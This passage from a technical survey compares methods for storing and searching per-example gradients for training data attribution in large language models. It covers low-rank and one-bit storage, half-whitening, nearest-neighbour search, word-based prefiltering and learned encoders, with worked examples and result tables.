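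Building the more accurate LoRIF indexes takes slightly longer than building LoGra's, 72 hours instead of 68 for OLMo-3 and 200 instead of 180 for Apertus. Faster queries make up for the extra time after about 46 batches of 1,000 queries on OLMo-3 and after 295 on Apertus.

LoRIF also retrieves texts that look more relevant than LoGra's. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the top result for each query from 1 to 5, without seeing the influence scores. On OLMo-3, LoRIF averaged 3.04 and LoGra 2.49. On Apertus, 16 per cent of LoRIF's top results were completely irrelevant, compared with 41 per cent of LoGra's. However, relevance is a poor substitute for influence. Retrieval by similarity of the model's internal representations scored 2.83 for relevance on OLMo-3, higher than LoGra, but its tail-patch score was only 0.14 per cent.

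In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) later used rank-one storage as a coarse filter to find fine-tuning examples that make a model easier to misuse. They projected each layer's gradient to 32 by 32, stored 64 numbers instead of 1,024, dropped the curvature correction and used only the last four transformer blocks. Embedding 939,343 examples with a 0.6-billion-parameter model took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They then removed the fifth of the data whose gradients best matched those of unsafe responses. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the rest reduced the success rate of an automated attack from 48 to 37 per cent.

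In a preliminary test on mathematics problems, Reddy and colleagues found that the projection dimension made little difference. This doesn't conflict with the GPT-2 results, because their test compared gradients without accounting for curvature, and the resulting scores may contain little that a larger projection could preserve.

### Retraining checks

LoRIF slightly outperformed LoGra in the leave-one-out test on GPT-2, but it did so with rank-32 factors on a corpus of only 1,024 sequences, so the result doesn't validate rank-one storage.

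The removal experiments on the full corpus also used rank 32. Deleting the lowest-ranked sequences showed a clearer difference between the methods than deleting the top-ranked ones. When Li and colleagues deleted the lowest-ranked quarter, average perplexity on the queries fell by 4.25 for LoRIF and 4.14 for LoGra. The difference is small but larger than its uncertainty across the ten queries.

### When rank one fails

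Suppose that a long document covers two unrelated topics, and that its gradient in some layer is

$$M = 1.0\; a_1 b_1^\top + 0.9\; a_2 b_2^\top ,$$

where all the vectors have length 1, $a_1$ is orthogonal to $a_2$, and $b_1$ to $b_2$. A query about the second topic has the gradient $a_2 b_2^\top$. The exact dot product is 0.9, but the best rank-one approximation keeps only the first topic and gives 0. A short note with the gradient $0.3\; a_2 b_2^\top$ would then outrank the document. Rank two would fix this example, but with ten equally strong topics, a rank-one approximation can keep at most a tenth of the squared length.

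Factoring each layer separately reduces the problem, since different topics may dominate in different layers. But rank-one storage can also fail on a single-topic document, because it keeps the gradient's largest component before the score accounts for curvature. Suppose a gradient has a component of size 3 along a direction with curvature 100, perhaps from common formatting, and one of size 1 along a direction with curvature 1. If the query has a component of size 1 along each direction and damping is negligible, the first component contributes 0.03 to the influence score and the second contributes 1, but rank-one storage keeps only the first.

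Multiplying by the inverse curvature before factoring would avoid this. Systems that factor EK-FAC query gradients use this order. LoRIF estimates the curvature from the factors, so it would need a separate curvature estimate to do the same.

Direct evidence on documents with several topics is lacking. The GPT-2 sequences are 512-token blocks cut from concatenated articles, so some contain the end of one article and the start of another. Li and colleagues include these blocks in their averages but do not report results for them separately.

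The closest evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who examined token-level scores without low-rank storage. In one document stating a routing rule, irrelevant item names scored highest under the usual loss, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With log-odds gradients, the words naming the outcome scored highest and the document rose to 12th. The most relevant words can therefore contribute only a small part of a document's summed gradient, the part a rank-one approximation is most likely to drop. Log-odds gradients might make rank-one storage safer by enlarging that part before factoring, but the benchmark didn't include this combination.

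## Data-fitted directions and low-bit storage

With 16 kB of disk space per training example, an index can hold 8,192 half-precision numbers or 131,072 signs. These values can measure the gradient along random directions or directions fitted to the training gradients. Most of the systems described so far use random directions and at least 16 bits per number. Heo and colleagues' method, eigenbasis-corrected one-bit gradient projection (EOGP), uses fitted directions and stores one bit for each.

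### How much a sign retains

Suppose a program replaces a vector $a$ of $k$ coordinates with their signs $b$ and a single scale $s$. The squared error is

$$\lVert a - s b\rVert^2 = \lVert a\rVert^2 - 2s\lVert a\rVert_1 + k s^2 ,$$

where $\lVert a\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. The best scale is their mean, $s = \lVert a\rVert_1/k$, and the vector $sb$ then retains $\lVert a\rVert_1^2/k$ of the squared length. If the coordinates are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, their mean absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the signs retain $2/\pi$ of the squared length, or about 64 per cent.

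In *TurboQuant*, Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues (2025) calculate the loss from optimally rounding normally distributed coordinates at other precisions. They also prove that no method using $b$ bits per coordinate can guarantee a loss below $1/4^b$ for every vector. A better one-bit code could therefore reduce the guaranteed loss from 36 per cent to 25 per cent at best.

For a random projection, the extra coordinates reduce the error far more than the lost precision increases it. If rounding loses a share $D$ of the squared length, the query stays at full precision, and the scores are rescaled to be right on average, then the standard error of the score for two unrelated gradients of length 1 is $1/\sqrt{k(1-D)}$, where $k$ is the number of coordinates.

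| Bits per number | Numbers in 16 kB | Squared length lost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8,192 | almost none | 0.0110 |
| 4 | 32,768 | 0.9% | 0.0055 |
| 2 | 65,536 | 11.7% | 0.0042 |
| 1 | 131,072 | 36% | 0.0035 |

Without the rescaling, taking signs shrinks every dot product to about $2/\pi$ of its value. This doesn't affect a ranking, because the factor is the same for every example.

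Signs do much worse when the coordinates differ greatly in size. They retain 98 per cent of the squared length of $(6, -4, 5, -5)$ but only 41 per cent of that of $(10, 1, -1, 1)$, which they turn into $(3.25, 3.25, -3.25, 3.25)$. This is a problem for fitted directions, which are usually chosen as the few along which the data vary most.

### Half-whitening

Write $H_\lambda = H + \lambda I$ for the damped curvature matrix. EOGP splits its inverse evenly between the two gradients:

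$$\tilde t_i = H_\lambda^{-1/2} g_i, \qquad \tilde q = H_\lambda^{-1/2} g_q, \qquad \tilde q^\top \tilde t_i = g_q^\top H_\lambda^{-1} g_i .$$

Heo and colleagues call this half-whitening. A projection that follows it only has to preserve dot products.

The $k$ numbers stored for each training example must be chosen before the queries are known. Heo and colleagues consider every linear method, meaning any method that stores $V^\top g_i$ and estimates the score as $g_q^\top M V^\top g_i$, where $V$ and $M$ are matrices with $k$ columns. To measure a method's error, they find, for each training example, the query that gives the largest squared error in the score among queries whose influence on themselves is at most 1. They then average these squared errors over the training examples.

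The best choice is to store the coordinates of $\tilde t_i$ along the $k$ leading eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, the average of $\tilde t_i \tilde t_i^\top$ over the training set. These are the top principal components of the half-whitened gradients, computed without subtracting the mean. If $\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$, the remaining error is $\sum_{j>k}\mu_j$. The proof has four steps:

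1. In half-whitened terms, the error for one example and one query is $\tilde q^\top (I - R)\,\tilde t_i$, where $R = H_\lambda^{1/2} M V^\top H_\lambda^{1/2}$ has rank at most $k$. The limit on the query becomes $\lVert\tilde q\rVert \le 1$.
2. The worst such query points along $(I-R)\,\tilde t_i$, so the worst squared error is $\lVert (I-R)\,\tilde t_i\rVert^2$. The problem is now to reconstruct the vectors $\tilde t_i$ from $k$ numbers each.
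3. By Pythagoras, no reconstruction within a given subspace beats the orthogonal projection onto it.
4. A projection onto $k$ dimensions retains $\sum_j \alpha_j\mu_j$ on average, where each weight $\alpha_j$ lies between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to at most $k$. The sum is largest when the $k$ largest eigenvalues get weight 1.

If $H$ is the second-moment matrix of the training gradients, with eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, then $\mu_j = \lambda_j/(\lambda_j+\lambda)$. The $\mu_j$ sum to the effective dimension $d_\lambda$. In the earlier example with eigenvalues $1/j^2$ and a damping of 0.0001, where $d_\lambda$ is 157, keeping 157 components leaves an error of 36 per cent of this sum, and keeping 1,000 leaves 6 per cent. Without damping, every $\mu_j$ would equal 1, so no direction would be better to keep than another.

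This formula may also explain why sign-only storage can be combined with principal components here. EOGP sets $\lambda$ to a tenth of a layer's mean curvature, so every direction with above-average curvature has a $\mu_j$ between 0.91 and 1. The leading coordinates would then all be about the same size, which is necessary when only their signs are stored.

### The pipeline

The exact components are infeasible to compute for a large model, so EOGP approximates them in two stages, separately for each linear layer, and then keeps only signs.

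1. EK-FAC supplies a set of directions, each pairing an eigenvector of the layer's activation covariance with one of its output-gradient covariance, and an estimate of the curvature along each. The program keeps the $m$ directions with the highest curvature and divides each coordinate by $\sqrt{\lambda_j + \lambda}$.
2. A principal-component analysis of these $m$ coordinates over a sample of training gradients gives an $m \times k$ matrix, which reduces them to $k$.
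3. The index stores one sign per coordinate and one half-precision scale per layer. Query gradients go through the first two steps but keep their full precision.

For the OLMo 2 models, $m$ is 262,144 and $k$ ranges from 256 to 8,192. The 32-billion-parameter model has 448 such layers, averaging about 70 million weights each, and the first step keeps about 0.4 per cent of a layer's directions. This step picks the pairs one by one, which avoids the drawback of the full grid in LoGra's principal-component option.

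The second step is needed because EK-FAC estimates the size of each coordinate but not the correlations between them. If two coordinates each have a mean square of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, keeping either one retains half of the squared length, while keeping their scaled sum retains 95 per cent. On the gradients used for fitting, the second step cannot do worse than the $k$ best EK-FAC directions. In a test on the 7-billion-parameter model, it improved agreement with uncompressed scores at every storage size.

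Heo and colleagues fit the components on 10,000 conversations, excluding the candidates and queries used in the tests. That is a small sample for a projection to 8,192 dimensions, so the last few thousand components probably describe individual conversations in the sample more than patterns that recur in new ones.

A variant called EOGP-R replaces the fitted matrix with random signs, a Hadamard transform and subsampling. The optimality result doesn't apply to this variant, but it can project each layer's gradient to as many as 32,768 numbers with little computation.

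### What quantization does to the scores

To isolate the rounding error, Heo and colleagues computed scores on GPT-2 twice with the same coordinates, once in half precision and once keeping only their signs. The table shows the median correlation between the two sets of scores over 481 queries. The column headings give the size of the one-bit version.

| | 12 kB | 24 kB | 96 kB |
|---|---|---|---|
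| EOGP | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| LoRIF | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| LoGra, random directions | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| LoGra, principal components | 0.75 | 0.57 | −0.36 |
| GraSS | 0.33 | 0.08 | −0.21 |

If the coordinates were independent normal variables, the correlation would be $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. EOGP's correlation is higher, perhaps because related gradients agree on many coordinates and the rounding errors average out.

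The results for LoGra and GraSS get worse as the number of coordinates grows. Heo and colleagues suggest that half-whitening helps by making the coordinates more equal in size. The order of operations probably matters too, because LoGra and GraSS apply the inverse curvature after projection. This can magnify rounding error along directions of low curvature, and a larger projection has more such directions. Storing only signs is therefore a poor way to shrink an existing LoGra index, at least without rescaling its coordinates first.

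Search engines for text and image embeddings have the same problem when they give equal bits to unequal components. *SAQ* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives more bits to the leading principal components and fewer or none to the rest. On embeddings, it matched the accuracy of an evenly divided 8-bit code with 5 to 6 bits per dimension. Dividing a gradient index's bits in the same way might help wherever half-whitening leaves the coordinates unequal.

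### Results on GPT-2

The main evidence for EOGP comes from GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, because retraining that model takes little compute. A full gradient takes 162 MB at half precision. Heo and colleagues compared EOGP with LoGra, GraSS and LoRIF at five sizes from 12 to 1,536 kB per example, using published retraining results for 100 half-size subsets.

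With 96 kB, EOGP had a higher linear datamodeling score (LDS) than any other compression method with 1,536 kB. With 384 kB, its LDS came close to that of uncompressed influence scores based on K-FAC, the version of EK-FAC without corrected eigenvalues. EOGP also did better in a removal test, where deleting the 50 to 300 passages it ranked highest raised perplexity more than deleting those chosen by the other compressed methods.

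In this comparison, EOGP stored signs while the other methods stored half-precision numbers, which let EOGP keep more coordinates. The extra coordinates don't explain its whole lead, because at the larger sizes EOGP also scored highest when every method used half precision.

The comparison may be unfair to LoRIF. Heo and colleagues ran it with 256 curvature directions, while Li and colleagues used 2,048 to 16,384 in their GPT-2 tests. Li and colleagues' most accurate index also took about 2.4 MB per example, more than the largest size tested in this comparison, though it was built from a different corpus.

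### Agreement with EK-FAC on larger models

For OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, Heo and colleagues measured how closely each method's scores matched uncompressed EK-FAC scores. At equal storage, EOGP's scores matched them more closely than the other methods' did. With less than 16 kB per example, EOGP remained competitive with methods using over 100 times as much storage.

Their evidence for using agreement with EK-FAC as a measure of quality comes from GPT-2. Across 28 configurations, LDS had a rank correlation of 0.95 with agreement on the top 20 (NDCG@20) and of 0.84 with agreement over the whole ranking. But 25 of the 28 configurations are a few compression methods at several sizes, and one of the other three is EK-FAC itself. More storage tends to raise both LDS and agreement with EK-FAC, which would produce a high correlation even if agreement were a poor guide to which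 of two good methods is better. It is unknown whether the relationship holds for a model 250 times larger.

Using EK-FAC as the reference also seems to favour EOGP, which takes its curvature and its first set of directions from EK-FAC. LoGra and GraSS estimate curvature from their own projected gradients, and any difference from EK-FAC counts as an error. Heo and colleagues checked this by applying EOGP's half-whitening to both methods. EOGP still did clearly better, and the modified methods generally did worse than the originals. Sharing the reference's curvature therefore doesn't fully explain EOGP's lead, though it could account for part of it. This possible bias doesn't affect the GPT-2 retraining results.

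### The cost of the shared matrices

With 2,048 signs per layer, the 32-billion-parameter model needs $448 \times (256 + 2)$ bytes, or 115.6 kB, per training example instead of a 62.4 GB gradient.

The 115.6 kB per example excludes the correction matrices. Each layer has one with 262,144 by 2,048 entries, which takes 1.07 GB in half precision, so all 448 take 481 GB. That is about four times the 116 GB needed to store the signs for a million examples. The signs and matrices take equal space at about 4.2 million examples, and Heo and colleagues point out that for 100 million examples the matrices add only 4.2 per cent. The EK-FAC eigenvectors take further space.

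Comparisons at equal storage per example therefore make EOGP look better than it is for small collections. For a million examples, storing 256 signs per layer takes 15 GB for the index and 60 GB for the matrices.

Building the index with EOGP is no slower than with LoGra. On one B200 GPU, EOGP took 0.247 seconds per example and LoGra took 0.278, so EOGP would need about 69 hours for a million examples. Fitting the correction matrices took another 18 minutes. However, the fitting starts from saved first-stage coordinates, which take up 235 MB per example, or about 2.3 TB for the 10,000 conversations.

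Processing queries also requires loading the matrices, which total 481 GB. Processing 100 queries against 1,000 stored examples took 60 seconds, including loading the matrices once for the whole batch. A single query would require loading the same amount of data.

### QLESS

*QLESS* (Ananta, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2025) uses low precision more simply. It keeps the random projections and cosine scores of LESS, the data-selection method of Xia and colleagues, and only reduces the precision of the 8,192 numbers in each stored vector. For $b$ bits, QLESS divides each number by the largest absolute value in its vector, multiplies by $2^{b-1}-1$ and rounds to a whole number. With one bit, it keeps only the sign. The index shrinks from 16.54 GB to 8.27, 4.14, 2.07 or 1.03 GB, depending on the number of bits.

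They fine-tuned five models on the highest-scoring 5 per cent of about 270,000 examples. The table shows average accuracy over three runs on the three benchmarks that LESS used.

| Model | Random 5% | LESS, 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.4 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 70.9 | 71.2 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 65.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.4 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 45.0 | 44.6 | 45.0 |
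| Mistral 7B | 59.4 | 59.7 | 58.5 | 57.8 | 58.5 | 58.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1 | 55.1 | 55.3 | 54.8 | 54.5 | 55.2 |
| Average | 58.8 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 59.0 | 58.9 | 59.1 |

The results from Ananta and colleagues are too close to support their conclusion that even one bit preserves the quality of the selection. On average, full-precision LESS beats random selection by only 0.7 points and LESS with one-bit storage beats it by 0.3, while the standard deviation between runs is as high as 3 points. On Mistral, random selection beats every low-precision version. Because full-precision LESS barely improves on random selection, this experiment can't measure how much compression reduces the quality of the selection.

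The mix of sources among the selected examples stayed about the same at 16, 8, 4 and 1 bits but shifted at 2 bits. With two bits the only possible values are −1, 0 and 1, and any number whose absolute value is less than half the maximum becomes 0. Among 8,192 normally distributed numbers, the largest is about four standard deviations from zero, so about 95 per cent of them become 0. The rounded vector then has a cosine of only about 0.51 with the original, compared with 0.80 for plain signs, which take half the space. Dividing by the mean absolute value instead of the maximum avoids most of this loss. In one test on Llama 2, it raised accuracy with two bits from 47.3 to 48.1.

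### Queries unlike the training gradients

Random directions treat all queries alike, but fitted directions can miss a query completely. Whether that matters depends on why the query is unusual.

A query gradient orthogonal to every training gradient has true influence scores of zero, so losing it is harmless. Exact principal components also avoid the leakage that *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* describes for random projections.

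Projection is dangerous when a query is about something that a few training examples do cover. Suppose that ten passages in a million mention an obscure village, and that their gradients share a component of size 1 along a direction where every other gradient is 0. The curvature along that direction is 0.00001, so with a damping of 0.0001, a unit query gradient along it has an influence score of about 9,100 with each of the ten passages and 0 with all the others. The direction's $\mu_j$ is only 0.09. If the other eigenvalues are $1/j^2$ as before, about 316 directions rank higher, so a projection to 256 principal components drops this one and all ten scores become 0.

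A random projection of the same half-whitened gradients to 256 numbers would find the passages easily. They would score around 9,100, give or take 800, while the highest score another passage would get by chance is roughly 360. The optimality result doesn't rule this out, because it averages the error over training examples, and ten examples in a million hardly affect the average.

Using more components would preserve information about the village only if the fitting sample included passages about it. A random sample of 10,000 passages has only about a 10% chance of including at least one of the ten passages about it. EOGP-R avoids this risk because its second step is random, but its first step still discards low-curvature directions.

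The published tests provide little evidence about such queries. Heo and colleagues drew their test queries from held-out parts of the same collections as the training data, and averages over ordinary queries would hide a few complete failures. Low-curvature directions may also not be expendable in general. Dropping them hardly changes damped influence scores, but *A Unified Theory* cites evidence that they may be crucial for predicting what happens when an example is removed from the training data.

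A program can at least check for the problem before searching, by computing the share of the half-whitened query's squared length that lies within the kept directions. If the share is low, recomputing some full gradients is worth the extra computation. The ranking may still be correct, since the missing part of the query may have no counterpart in the training data.

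## Nearest-neighbour search and filtering of candidates

An exact scan compares a query gradient with every vector in the gradient index, which for a large collection means reading terabytes from disk. Approximate nearest-neighbour search avoids most of this reading by grouping or linking similar gradients in advance. Prefiltering first picks a short list using a fast test that needs no gradients, such as shared words, then computes gradient scores only for that list.

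| | Training gradients needed | Read for one query | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scan | All | The whole index | Nothing |
| Approximate search | All | Part of the index | Good matches in the part it skips |
| Prefiltering | Those on the short list | A text or embedding index, then the short list | Influential examples that don't resemble the query |

### Influence as a search for the largest dot product

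Search libraries take one vector per item and a similarity measure such as a dot product or a distance. Half-whitening puts an influence score in this form by multiplying the projected query and training gradients by $(H+\lambda I)^{-1/2}$. The score is then the dot product $q^\top t_i$ of the resulting query vector $q$ and training vector $t_i$. The most influential example is the one whose stored vector $t_i$ has the largest dot product with $q$, and finding it is called maximum inner-product search.

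The largest dot product doesn't always belong to the nearest vector. For $q = (1, 0)$, the vector $(3, 0)$ has a dot product of 3 and lies at a distance of 2, while $(1, 0)$ has a dot product of only 1 and lies at a distance of 0. The two quantities are related by

$$\lVert q - t_i\rVert^2 = \lVert q\rVert^2 + \lVert t_i\rVert^2 - 2\,q^\top t_i ,$$

so they give the same ranking if all stored vectors have the same length. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, use LoGra in this form, dividing each corrected gradient by its length. The score is then a cosine.

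A program can also equalize the lengths without changing the dot products. It appends the coordinate $\sqrt{M^2 - \lVert t_i\rVert^2}$ to each stored vector $t_i$ and a zero to $q$, where $M$ is the length of the longest stored vector. This works badly with outliers. If typical vectors and the query have length 1 and one outlier has length 100, the squared distances from the query to all typical vectors lie between 9,999 and 10,003, so a search structure can barely use distance to tell them apart.

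Such outliers are common. In a text-classification example, Pruthi and colleagues removed misclassified training examples from the results, because their large gradients made them strong matches for many unrelated queries.

Searching the same index for $-q$ returns the examples with the most negative influence first. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that some indexes in FAISS, a widely used search library, can also rank by the absolute value of the dot product, which finds strong effects in both directions at once. It adds that such libraries help only with scores that reduce to vector similarity. The token selection that Yu and colleagues tested doesn't reduce to vector similarity, because it needs a separate score for every token.

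### Clusters and graphs

The two most common search structures are inverted files and graphs. An inverted file (IVF) groups the stored vectors into clusters and records the centre of each. The program compares a query with the centres, then scans only the clusters whose centres are closest. Scanning more clusters takes longer but misses fewer near neighbours. A graph index such as HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) links each vector to similar ones. The search follows these links towards the query, using long-range links first and short-range links later. According to *Bang for the Buck* (2025), graph indexes need more memory and take longer to build than inverted files.

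The usual measure of accuracy is recall, the share of the exact top $k$ that the approximate search returns. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes an index of 11 billion text embeddings of 1,024 numbers each. The index combines an inverted file with product quantization, which replaces short pieces of a vector with references to a small set of typical pieces. This reduces each embedding from 4,096 bytes to 64, and the whole index takes 808 GB.

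In a test that used 1,000 passages from the index as queries, the search returned the passage's own entry in the top ten 96.8 per cent of the time. This test is easy because the right answer is identical to the query before compression. In a gradient search, even the best match may have a cosine similarity to the query far below 1.

Clusters are less useful for search when cosines are low. Suppose an index has 65,536 coordinates and the right example has a cosine of 0.05 with the query, enough for an exact scan to find it among a million unrelated ones. If stored vectors have a typical cosine of 0.1 with their cluster's centre, the query's expected cosine with the right centre is only 0.005, while typical chance cosines with other centres are around 0.004. The search would have to scan about a tenth of the clusters to have an even chance of finding the example. If the typical cosine with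 the centre were 0.3, the right cluster would usually be among the first few. How well approximate search works therefore depends on how tightly real gradients cluster, which may differ between models and collections.

Long vectors also take up a lot of space in these structures. A graph search jumps between distant parts of the index, so it works best when all the vectors fit in memory. A million vectors of 65,536 four-byte numbers take 262 GB. Product quantization at half a bit per coordinate, as in the embedding index, would reduce this to 4 GB, but its effect on gradient rankings would need testing.

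For one layer, LoRIF computes $(u_q^\top u_i)(v_q^\top v_i)$ from low-rank factors. This isn't a dot product of the stored numbers, so a standard search library would need the full matrix, which cancels the space saved by low-rank storage. A custom inverted file could avoid this by rebuilding each matrix once to choose its cluster, then storing only the factors.

Even when approximate search works well, it saves little reading time on a large batch of queries, because an exact scan can read the index once for the whole batch. Reading TrackStar's 87 TB index of C4 at 5 GB per second takes about five hours, and reading 1 per cent of it takes about three minutes. But if each query needs a different random 1 per cent of the clusters, 100 queries together need 63 per cent of the index, and 1,000 need nearly all of it.

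### Approximate search on stored gradients

In 2020, Pruthi and colleagues proposed approximate search for TracIn. For each training example, they concatenate the gradients from all checkpoints into one vector, after random projection if necessary, and load it into a nearest-neighbour library. The dot product of two such vectors is the sum of the checkpoints' contributions if the learning rates are included as weights. They do not report the search's recall.

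*DMin* (Lin, Lao and Zhao, 2024) applies a similar idea to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps. It normalizes and compresses the gradient at each of several steps, concatenates the results and builds a nearest-neighbour index. Compression reduces the gradients for each training image from about 40 GB to 80 kB, and a search takes less than a second. However, the collection has only about 9,300 images, so the vectors take 0.74 GB in total. A program could hold them in memory and compare a query with every one in well under a second.

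Bergson supports both exact search and approximate search through FAISS. The accuracy tests that Quirke and colleagues describe compare attribution methods, not the two kinds of search. There appear to be no published measurements of recall on per-example gradients, but Bergson makes it easy to run the same query gradients through both searches and count how many of the exact top results the approximate search returns. Using stored training gradients as queries would repeat the weakness of the embedding test.

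### FastIF's short list

Prefiltering relies on the assumption that influential examples lie near the query in some space that can be searched quickly. Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020), in *FastIF*, tested this on a BERT model fine-tuned on about 390,000 examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. FastIF uses FAISS to find the $k$ training examples whose final internal representations in the model are nearest to the query's, and computes influence scores only for those.

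| Short list | Original inverse-Hessian estimate | Faster estimate | Faster estimate, 4 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | More than 2 hours | – | – |
| 10,000 | 14.7 min | 6.6 min | 2.4 min |
| 1,000 | 10.9 min | 3.1 min | 1.5 min |

The short list alone makes the search 8 to 10 times faster. The reported speed-up of about 80 times also depends on an estimate of the inverse Hessian that takes less compute and on three additional GPUs.

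The nearest 50,000 examples included close to 60 per cent of the most influential ones, and the nearest 5,000 included about 20 per cent. Guo and colleagues put the recall of random lists of those sizes at about 15 and 1.5 per cent. The eightyfold speed-up applies to a list of only the nearest 1,000 examples. These are all among the nearest 5,000, so recall for that list can't exceed about 20 per cent.

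Better scoring can't recover the missing examples. If $R$ is the true top $k$, $C$ the short list and $S \subseteq C$ the final top $k$, then

$$\frac{|S \cap R|}{k} \le \frac{|C \cap R|}{k} .$$

The two sides are equal when the scores are exact, because every member of $R$ on the list then outranks everything else on the list. Compressed scores can reduce final recall further.

Guo and colleagues also found correlations above 95 per cent between FastIF's scores and the original influence scores. That comparison can only include examples that both methods scored, so it doesn't measure what the filter left out. Their retraining test is more reassuring, because removing up to 100 examples chosen with FastIF changed the query loss about as much as removing those chosen from the full training set. Choosing examples to remove may therefore require only a good set of influential ones, not the exact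 top 100.

The gradient dot product for a linear layer suggests why recall is low. For two one-token gradients, it is $(a^\top a')(\delta^\top\delta')$. Representation similarity resembles the first factor but does not include the second. A training example that the model already predicts confidently has an output gradient near zero, so it can be the query's nearest neighbour yet have almost no influence. After fine-tuning, many examples are probably like this, and they take up places on the short list.

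### Filtering by shared words

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues studied models with up to 52 billion parameters. Calculating gradients for the whole pretraining corpus took too much compute for models of this size, so in some experiments they used TF-IDF, a family of word-matching formulas, to choose 10,000 candidate sequences per query, and computed EK-FAC scores only for those.

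Their formula is a modified BM25. It records only whether a token occurs in a document, not how often, and then reduces to a sum over matching tokens of

$$\text{IDF}(t) = \ln\left(\frac{C - n_t + 0.5}{n_t + 0.5} + 1\right) ,$$

where $C$ is the number of documents and $n_t$ the number that contain token $t$. In a corpus of 10 million documents, a token that occurs in 100 of them contributes 11.5, while one that occurs in half of them contributes 0.7. A single rare name therefore counts as much as 16 common words.

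The filter produced some meaningful results, but Grosse and colleagues warn that it biases the results significantly. Two queries may have different influential sequences because the influences differ, or merely because different sequences passed the filter. Filtering by shared tokens also hides cases where a model generalizes between texts related only at an abstract level, which are some of the most interesting cases for researchers who study generalization. Grosse and colleagues instead searched an unfiltered sample and shared the gradient computations among many queries.

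### When influential examples don't resemble the query

Word matching handles light paraphrase well. In the retrieval test by Hinterleitner and colleagues, BM25 chose the five candidates, and the original example was always among them. When the answer was also paraphrased, rather than newly generated, the full gradient ranked the original first 99.3 per cent of the time. But the paraphrases kept many distinctive words. For example, "Can brain cells move?" became "Are brain cells capable of moving?", and few other training examples are likely to mention brain cells.

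Translations are much harder to find with a word filter. For the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the French sentence "Le premier président des États-Unis fut George Washington" shares little except the name. An English travel guide to George, a town in the state of Washington, shares both names and several common words, so it would score higher. A word filter would discard the translation before any gradient was computed, although a multilingual embedding model could match it.

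A word filter can miss texts that share only a procedure with the query, even when both are in the same language. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* argues that models learn to reason from texts that demonstrate a procedure. For a question about the slope of a line through two given points, such a text might be a short program that computes slopes, without the question's numbers or perhaps even the word "slope". A word filter would rank pages that happen to contain the same numbers higher, because numbers are rare tokens.

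Examples with negative influence may resemble the query in only one respect. Pruthi and colleagues trained a classifier to sort encyclopedia articles into 14 classes and examined an article on Manuel Azaña, a president of Spain. Articles on a Polish Renaissance poet, an American pop singer and an Irish musician were among the training examples that most opposed the correct class, "office holder". All three belong to the class "artist" but mention politics. A filter based on overall similarity would probably select articles on other politicians instead.

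Representations can do better in such cases if they capture the feature that causes the confusion. Pruthi and colleagues found castles among the opposing examples for an image of a church, and French bulldogs among those for a Boston bulldog. In FastIF's test, the filter had higher recall for harmful examples than for helpful ones when the model's prediction was correct, but the reverse was true when the prediction was wrong.

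Sun and colleagues measured how well similarity predicts the effects of training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on random subsets of four instruction collections, then computed linear datamodeling scores for GTE-Small, a general text-embedding model, and AirRep, an encoder they trained for attribution.

| Method | Numbers per example | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
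| TF-IDF | – | 0.025 | 0.072 | 0.052 | 0.249 |
| GTE-Small | 384 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.268 |
| The model's own last layer | 896 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.119 |
| LoGra | 18,432 | 0.198 | 0.124 | 0.149 | 0.268 |
| AirRep | 384 | 0.211 | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.461 |

Text embeddings did as well as gradients on SafeRLHF, a collection of safe and unsafe answers, but had almost no predictive value on FLAN, which mixes many language tasks. These scores show that a filter tested on one collection may fail on another, though they don't directly measure the recall of a short list.

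### Filtering with smaller gradients

A small gradient index can replace the text filter. Suppose the index holds a million unrelated examples and one whose true cosine with the query is 0.05. With 4,096 coordinates, a median of about 690 unrelated examples would outscore this last example, and noise in its own score could raise that number to many thousands, so the scores are too noisy for a final ranking. But a short list of the 14,000 highest-scoring examples would still include it about 84 per cent of the time. Rescoring the list with 65,536 coordinates would then usually rank it first.

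At four bytes per number, the first pass reads 16.4 GB and the second reads 3.7 GB, instead of 262 GB. If the projection matrix is dense and random, the first 4,096 of the 65,536 coordinates can be stored separately as the small index. Unlike a text filter, this method finds examples that translate the query or use the same procedure, as long as their gradients match the query's, but it still requires a gradient for every training example.

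### Encoders trained to predict influence

A learned encoder is a small model that maps a text to a short vector, trained so that dot products between vectors predict influence. Indexing a new example then requires running the encoder once instead of computing a gradient of the large model. *DATE-LM* (2025) describes an earlier system, MATES, which trains a BERT-based model to approximate each training example's influence.

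AirRep learns from the results of retraining rather than from gradients. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the 0.5-billion-parameter model separately on each of 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples and measured the resulting losses on held-out examples. They then trained a 30-million-parameter encoder to predict which of two subsets would lower the loss on a given example more. Because the encoder is trained on measured losses, AirRep can in principle correct errors in the influence formula as well as avoid compression error.

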